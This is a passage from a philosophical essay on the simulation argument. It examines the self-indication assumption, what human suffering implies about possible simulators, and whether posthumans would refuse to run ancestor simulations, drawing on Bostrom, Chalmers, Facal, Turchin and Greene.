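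Some philosophers also accept the self-indication assumption, which holds that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist, other things equal. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) formulates it as reasoning as if you were randomly selected from all the observers who might exist. In the usual example, a woman goes to sleep before someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes once, on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Under the assumption, all three possible awakenings are equally likely, so when she wakes she should think the chance of heads is one in three.

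Consider an example with ten equally likely worlds. Nine of them contain one nonsim and nobody else, because posthumans refuse to run simulations. The tenth contains one nonsim and 100 sims. If you use indifference alone, you give each world one chance in ten and divide that chance evenly among the people in it, so your chance of being a sim is about 10 per cent. Under the self-indication assumption, you divide your confidence evenly among all 110 possible people. Since 100 of them are sims, your chance of being one rises to about 91 per cent.

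Your confidence in refusal also falls, from 90 per cent to 9 in 110, or about 8 per cent, even though you have learned nothing new about posthuman ethics. Your existence counts as evidence against refusal because there are fewer people for you to be if posthumans refuse.

In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping makes no such adjustment. He combines extinction and refusal into one hypothesis, that nobody creates sims, and gives it the same initial probability as the hypothesis that somebody does. He assumes that we would be certain to exist under either hypothesis, so our existence favours neither. The probability that we are sims is therefore just under 50 per cent, however many sims there might be. With the same initial probabilities and 100 sims for every nonsim, the self-indication assumption would give 98 per cent.

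*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) discusses the idea that advanced civilizations are lying dormant until the universe is colder and they can compute far more. The paper suggests that, if that later era of computing is possible, the self-indication assumption may make it more likely that we are a simulation of history than that we are the sole original population. Its main rival, the self-sampling assumption, may do the same. Under that assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. But if you are 90 per cent confident that almost every civilization would refuse to run such simulations, the self-sampling assumption gives only a 10 per cent chance that we are simulated, the same as indifference does.

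The self-indication assumption can also seem to support extinction, because there would be more nonsims at our stage if civilizations often got this far and then died out than if they hardly ever got this far. Mark Xu disputes this argument in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, drawing on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. Sims are observers too, so if the surviving civilizations created enough of them, the assumption would favour survival and simulation instead.

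Thomas also got odds of 10 to 1 that you are a sim, or about 91 per cent, from a 0.9 chance that there are no sims. But his 0.9 was the chance assuming you are a nonsim. If your 90 per cent makes the same assumption, your overall confidence that there are no sims should be only about 8 per cent. If 90 per cent is instead your overall confidence, you must be about 99.9 per cent sure that there are no sims assuming you are a nonsim, and his method also gives a 10 per cent chance that you are a sim.

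So it matters how people arrive at the 90 per cent. Most would probably reach a figure like that by thinking about what our descendants would do, while assuming that we are not sims. In that case, Thomas's reasoning leads to 91 per cent. They could avoid this result by raising their estimate to 99.9 per cent, but they would need some reason to think so much better of posthumans.

Many philosophers reject the self-indication assumption because it favours large populations so strongly. Suppose physicists have two equally good theories, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepted the assumption could conclude, without an experiment, that the more populous theory was almost certainly true.

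The assumption has the same effect on confidence in refusal. Suppose there will be 100,000 sims for every nonsim if refusal fails, as in the first row of the table. Under the assumption, someone who began 99.9 per cent sure of near-universal refusal should be 99 per cent confident that she is a sim. For that confidence to fall to 50 per cent, she would have to begin by giving refusal no more than one chance in 100,000 of failing. These are the same thresholds as in the table, because the assumption treats possible worlds in which posthumans run simulations much like actual civilizations that run them.

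## What our suffering and our own choices tell us

Estimates of how many civilizations would refuse to run ancestor simulations are based mostly on guesses about what posthumans would want. What we can see of our own world also gives us some evidence, and our descendants may provide more if they one day have to decide whether to run such simulations.

On HedWeb, David Pearce answers a critic who says that if we live in an ancestor simulation, our descendants can't have abolished suffering. Pearce concludes instead that suffering is "strong presumptive evidence" that our descendants will never run ancestor simulations with conscious people in them.

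He seems to reason that posthumans would not create a world with suffering in it, so they did not create ours, which has suffering, and we are not sims. And if we are not sims, our descendants will almost certainly never run ancestor simulations, as Bostrom concludes at the end of his 2003 paper.

Nobody disputes that our world contains suffering, so the argument depends on the claim that posthumans would not create such a world. Suffering does give them a reason to refuse, since few people would object to simulating a painless history. But our own suffering doesn't show that they would refuse. A faithful simulation of the twentieth century would contain the same wars and toothaches as the real one, so having a toothache can't help you tell which one you are in.

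Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, defends a similar argument at greater length. Simulators would have almost complete knowledge of their simulation and almost complete power over it, so if they allow pointless suffering, they can't be good. But Facal thinks they probably would be good, because only a cooperative species could build the computers needed, cooperation requires altruism, and altruism tends to spread to outsiders, as it did when countries abolished slavery and gave women the vote. Facal therefore thinks it more likely that nobody is simulating us than that cruel people are.

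This comparison leaves out how many simulations the cruel people might run. Very few people send junk email, but their messages make up a large share of all email.

### If only the callous run simulations

Turchin, Batin and colleagues, in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), think the most likely simulators are artificial intelligences. They argue that if benevolent AIs don't simulate a past full of human suffering, then whoever is simulating us is cruel or more or less indifferent. They accept that this lowers the probability that we are simulated, but perhaps only from 99.999 to 99.9 per cent.

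A simple case gives the same figures. Suppose again that one civilization in ten becomes posthuman and that each of these runs a million simulations. Ninety-nine per cent of them run only painless simulations, and 1 per cent run histories like ours. For every unsimulated history there are then, on average:

- 0.1 × 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 99,000 painless simulations;
- 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 simulated histories like ours.

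Suppose someone doesn't yet know whether her world contains suffering. If the 100,000 simulated worlds and the one unsimulated world have equal populations, her chance of being a sim is 100,000 in 100,001, or 99.999 per cent. Then she stubs her toe. Her pain rules out the 99,000 painless worlds and leaves 1,000 simulated worlds and the unsimulated one, so her chance of being a sim falls to 1,000 in 1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. She has also learned that her simulators, if she has any, belong to the callous 1 per cent.

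Her suffering is evidence that she is not a sim, and it cuts the odds that she is one by a factor of 100. But f_sim covers only people with experiences like ours, and people who have never felt pain hardly qualify. So someone who has already lowered her estimate of f_I because posthumans would object to suffering can't lower f_sim again because there is suffering in the world.

Suffering might even count against universal benevolence. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident that every posthuman civilization runs a million painless simulations and nothing else, and 10 per cent confident in the 99-to-1 split. One person in 100,001 lives in a world with suffering if every civilization is benevolent, compared with 1,001 in 100,001 if 1 per cent are callous. If you reason as though you could have been any of these people, your suffering favours the split by 1,001 to 1, and your confidence in universal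 benevolence drops below 1 per cent. Pearce asks why posthumans wouldn't fill their computers with paradises, but on this reasoning, the more paradises they run, the less likely we would be to find ourselves outside one.

Chalmers discusses a similar argument that ants can't be conscious, because if they were, we should expect to be ants. He doubts that we should expect to be typical of all conscious beings, and points out that the simulation argument doesn't require that assumption. If you compare yourself only with people whose experiences are like yours, you can't infer from a stubbed toe whether all posthumans are benevolent.

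### How to simulate history without hurting anyone

Ethical simulators who still wanted a human history might try to leave out the suffering by filling the simulation with philosophical zombies, who would experience nothing. Anyone who is conscious knows that she is not a zombie. Turchin and colleagues point out that if consciousness takes a lot of resources to simulate and has no practical use, most simulations might contain only zombies, and being conscious would be evidence of living in the real world. But this evidence has the same limit as the evidence from suffering. It rules out only the zombie simulations, and a few careless simulators could still create more conscious people than ever lived outside a simulation.

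Simulators could also switch off the worst pain. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a benevolent intelligence might turn people into zombies, who feel nothing, whenever their pain passed a certain threshold, and give them false memories of it afterwards. Bostrom mentions a more extreme version, in which there is no suffering in the world and all our memories of it are illusions. He calls this far-fetched and notes that you can take it seriously only when you are not suffering. Even a toothache is enough to refute it while the pain lasts. Only someone in agony could refute the threshold version, and only during the agony, because afterwards she couldn't tell her memory of it from a false one.

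Facal objects that remembering pain can itself be painful, and that it is hard to see why simulators would give us such memories. The first objection is a good one, because a woman with false memories of torture would be spared the torture itself but would still have nightmares, and might be afraid of strangers for the rest of her life.

They would also have to get the memory from somewhere. In his 2024 reply to critics, Chalmers says that the obvious way to produce detailed false memories of people and places is to simulate them. The same may be true of pain. If simulators could produce a convincing memory of torture only by simulating torture, they would need at least one victim, though they might adapt that victim's memory for everyone else.

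The simulators could also simulate only some people in full. The others would be what Bostrom calls shadow-people, simulated just well enough that nobody notices anything odd. In the earlier example of 100 people, the simulators could make the 98 with good lives conscious and use shadow-people for the slave and the dying child. Every conscious person would then have a tolerable life. A comfortable person can't refute this from her own experience. The slave could refute it from his, but telling her how much he was suffering wouldn't settle it for her, because a shadow-person would say the same thing.

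Believing this would be dangerous, because it would give comfortable people an excuse to ignore everyone else's pain. We also have little reason to believe it. Bostrom says it is not clear how many fewer resources shadow-people would need than real people. He adds that most sims would live in single-mind simulations only if these outnumbered full ancestor simulations by about 100 billion to one. Schwitzgebel takes small simulations more seriously, and thinks that if we are sims, there is a substantial chance that our world is no bigger than a city or even a room. But he expects simulators to choose small worlds because they need fewer resources, and that gives simulators no particular reason to leave out the unhappy people.

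Finally, simulators could let people suffer and make it up to them after they die. Turchin and colleagues describe "resurrectional" simulations, in which a future intelligence reruns the world to reconstruct the dead and then wakes them somewhere better. The people inside would notice nothing different until they died, so our suffering is no evidence against this kind of simulation.

Resurrection might not produce many sims, however. Turchin and colleagues think that one run could be enough if it was done correctly. If one civilization in ten became posthuman, and each of those ran one resurrection simulation and no others, there would be one simulated history for every ten unsimulated ones, and f_sim would be about 9 per cent. They also mention a motive that would require many runs. A benevolent intelligence might create so many copies of people in its own care that nobody was likely to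 be a copy controlled by a cruel one. They question whether this is feasible or desirable.

### Excuses for the simulators

Well-meaning simulators might also be unable to prevent our suffering because they have lost control of the simulation, though Schwitzgebel thinks it more likely that they prefer not to intervene. Facal considers simulators who don't intervene because they want to see what happens, and replies that decent ones would make the simulation stop automatically if the suffering became unbearable. Facal admits that we might not have reached that point yet. But a limit that allowed the Black Death and the Holocaust would be a weak safeguard.

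Or the suffering might serve some greater good. Schwitzgebel considers Leibniz's view that this is the best of all possible worlds, and Eleonore Stump's suggestion that God might give people only the suffering that offers them the best chance to flourish. He says someone who already knew the creator was good might accept such a view, but nobody would arrive at it by looking at the world. In Facal's more practical example, the simulators might learn from us how to stop a pandemic, and save more people in their world than they hurt in ours. Facal replies that they could have used beings that feel nothing. That seems right for pandemics, where even crude models can be useful, but it is less clear that historians could learn what they wanted to know from such beings.

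In *Natural evil*, Dainton uses simulations to defend God against blame. He argues that civilizations much more advanced than ours will be able to create artificial worlds. As Bostrom explains in his FAQ, natural disasters in a simulated world could result from the simulators' free choices, and the world God created might contain no natural evil. This may clear God of blame, but it makes the simulators responsible for earthquakes and childhood cancer.

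Facal replies that every excuse adds a detail to the simulation hypothesis and so makes it less probable. That is true of each excuse taken separately, but the probability that we are sims depends on the combined probability of all the possible reasons for simulating us, including the bad ones. Facal also doubts that one malevolent person could have the resources to simulate a whole universe. On Bostrom's figures, an ancestor simulation would need far less computing power than that.

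### Running one ourselves

Bostrom says that if we created our own ancestor simulations, this would be strong evidence against both extinction and refusal, and we would have to conclude that we are sims. It would be very surprising for us to survive and choose to run them if almost no civilizations like ours did.

Suppose our descendants think there is a 90 per cent chance that only one posthuman civilization in ten million runs ancestor simulations, and a 10 per cent chance that half of them do. Suppose also that simulated civilizations make the same choices as unsimulated ones. On the figures used before, our descendants start with about an 11 per cent chance of being sims. The chance that they would decide to run simulations is one in ten million if refusal is almost universal, and one in two if it isn't. So if they do decide to run them, they should be nearly certain that half of all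 posthuman civilizations do the same and that they themselves are sims. If they refuse, their confidence in near-universal refusal rises only from 90 to about 95 per cent, and their chance of being sims falls from about 11 to 6 per cent. Refusing would therefore be some evidence that they are not sims, but running simulations would be much stronger evidence that they are.

Bostrom's FAQ suggests that simulators might prevent simulated civilizations from using too much computing power, or shut them down when they start to. Most civilizations might then be simulated and never run simulations of their own. Suppose simulators always stop a civilization just as it starts its first ancestor simulation. Almost every civilization about to start one would be simulated, but every civilization watching the results would be unsimulated. On this assumption, our descendants should be most worried just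 before they start their first simulation, and relieved if it runs.

Chalmers raises a different objection, that we know we are not the sims we create. If you create a trillion sims and none of them has the experience of creating any, you can't be one of them. Posthumans who simulated the twenty-first century would be in this position. According to Chalmers, Bostrom thinks that if the trillion sims were perfect copies of you, including your experience of creating them, you should conclude that you are probably a copy, though many philosophers disagree.

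But creating sims could still be evidence that somebody else created you. Chalmers imagines pressing a red button that creates a trillion sims, each with the experience of pressing a green one. You know you are not one of them, but for all you know, someone who pressed a green button created a trillion sims who experience pressing a red one, and you are one of those. This doesn't apply if we are the only unsimulated people like us, because then nobody else could have created us.

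### Refusing in order to be real

Suppose our descendants would much rather not be sims, perhaps because they agree with Schwitzgebel that sims are at the mercy of cruel or careless beings. Should they refuse to run simulations because refusing would make it less likely that they are sims?

Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news. This can favour refusing to run ancestor simulations, because a 6 per cent chance of being a sim is much better news than near certainty. Under causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best effects. This gives you no such reason to refuse, because refusing can't change whether somebody is already simulating you. Similarly, if the same gene caused heart disease and a taste for liquorice, giving up liquorice might be good news about your heart, but it wouldn't make your heart healthier.

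In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene adds a danger that matters under both theories. Margaret, a computer scientist, has written a program that will run millions of simulations of her past life. To keep the simulated Margarets from endlessly running simulations of their own, the program terminates any who choose to run it. Running the program is worth 1 to Margaret if she is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0.

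Margaret expects any simulated Margarets to decide as she does, for the same reasons. If running the program would create a million of them, then given that she runs it, her chance of being the original is one in 1,000,001. The expected value of running it is therefore almost −1, so under evidential decision theory she should not run it. Under causal decision theory, it is hard for her to reach a stable decision, because whichever choice she expects to make gives her a reason to make the other. If she expects to refrain, she should think the original Margaret refrained too, so there are no simulations and running the program is safe. If she expects to run it, she is almost certainly a simulation, and running it will kill her.

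Greene thinks similar reasoning may apply to us, since scientists shouldn't run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy the world. The motive here is self-preservation, but it would lead to the same refusal Pearce expects from compassion. Greene also answers the worry that some individual would run simulations anyway. Individuals might also get hold of nuclear weapons or destructive nanobots, and a civilization that couldn't prevent this would probably die out before it became posthuman.

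That is one of the better arguments for the enforcement premise, but fear of termination might not last. If one person in an unsimulated civilization broke the ban, nothing would happen. The others would then have good evidence that running simulations was safe, and possibly that they were unsimulated, so they could run millions more.

Our own refusal is also evidence mainly about civilizations that think as we do. If we refuse out of compassion, that is some evidence that other compassionate civilizations refuse. But in the stubbed-toe example, the callous 1 per cent ran all 1,000 of the simulated histories like ours, and our compassion gives us little reason to think that they would refuse.

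### Fear of judgement

Bostrom suggests a reason to behave well that might persuade even the callous. If nobody can be sure that they are unsimulated, everybody has to consider that simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps in an afterlife and perhaps according to moral standards. Even an unsimulated civilization therefore has a reason to behave ethically, which gives everyone else more reason to do so, and so on, in what Bostrom calls a "virtuous circle".

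Fear of being punished by our simulators might make people kinder in general, but it is a poor reason to refuse to run ancestor simulations. If a civilization with a miserable past is simulated, its simulators were willing to simulate misery. It would have to fear that they would punish it for doing the same. This is possible, since some parents who smoke punish their children for smoking. But cruel simulators might enjoy watching our simulations, and indifferent ones wouldn't care. Well-meaning simulators who thought an afterlife made up for the suffering would presumably accept the same excuse from us, so fear of them would be a reason to give our sims an afterlife rather than to create no sims.

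If we have simulators, they should also have worried that somebody was judging them. They simulated us anyway, so either the fear wasn't strong enough to stop them or they didn't expect their judges to object. In the FAQ, Bostrom says it is a little more credible that simulators would reward us according to familiar moral norms if their ancestors recognised those norms. Our simulators may well have kept the norms against murder and theft, but they either have no norm against running ancestor simulations or don't obey it.
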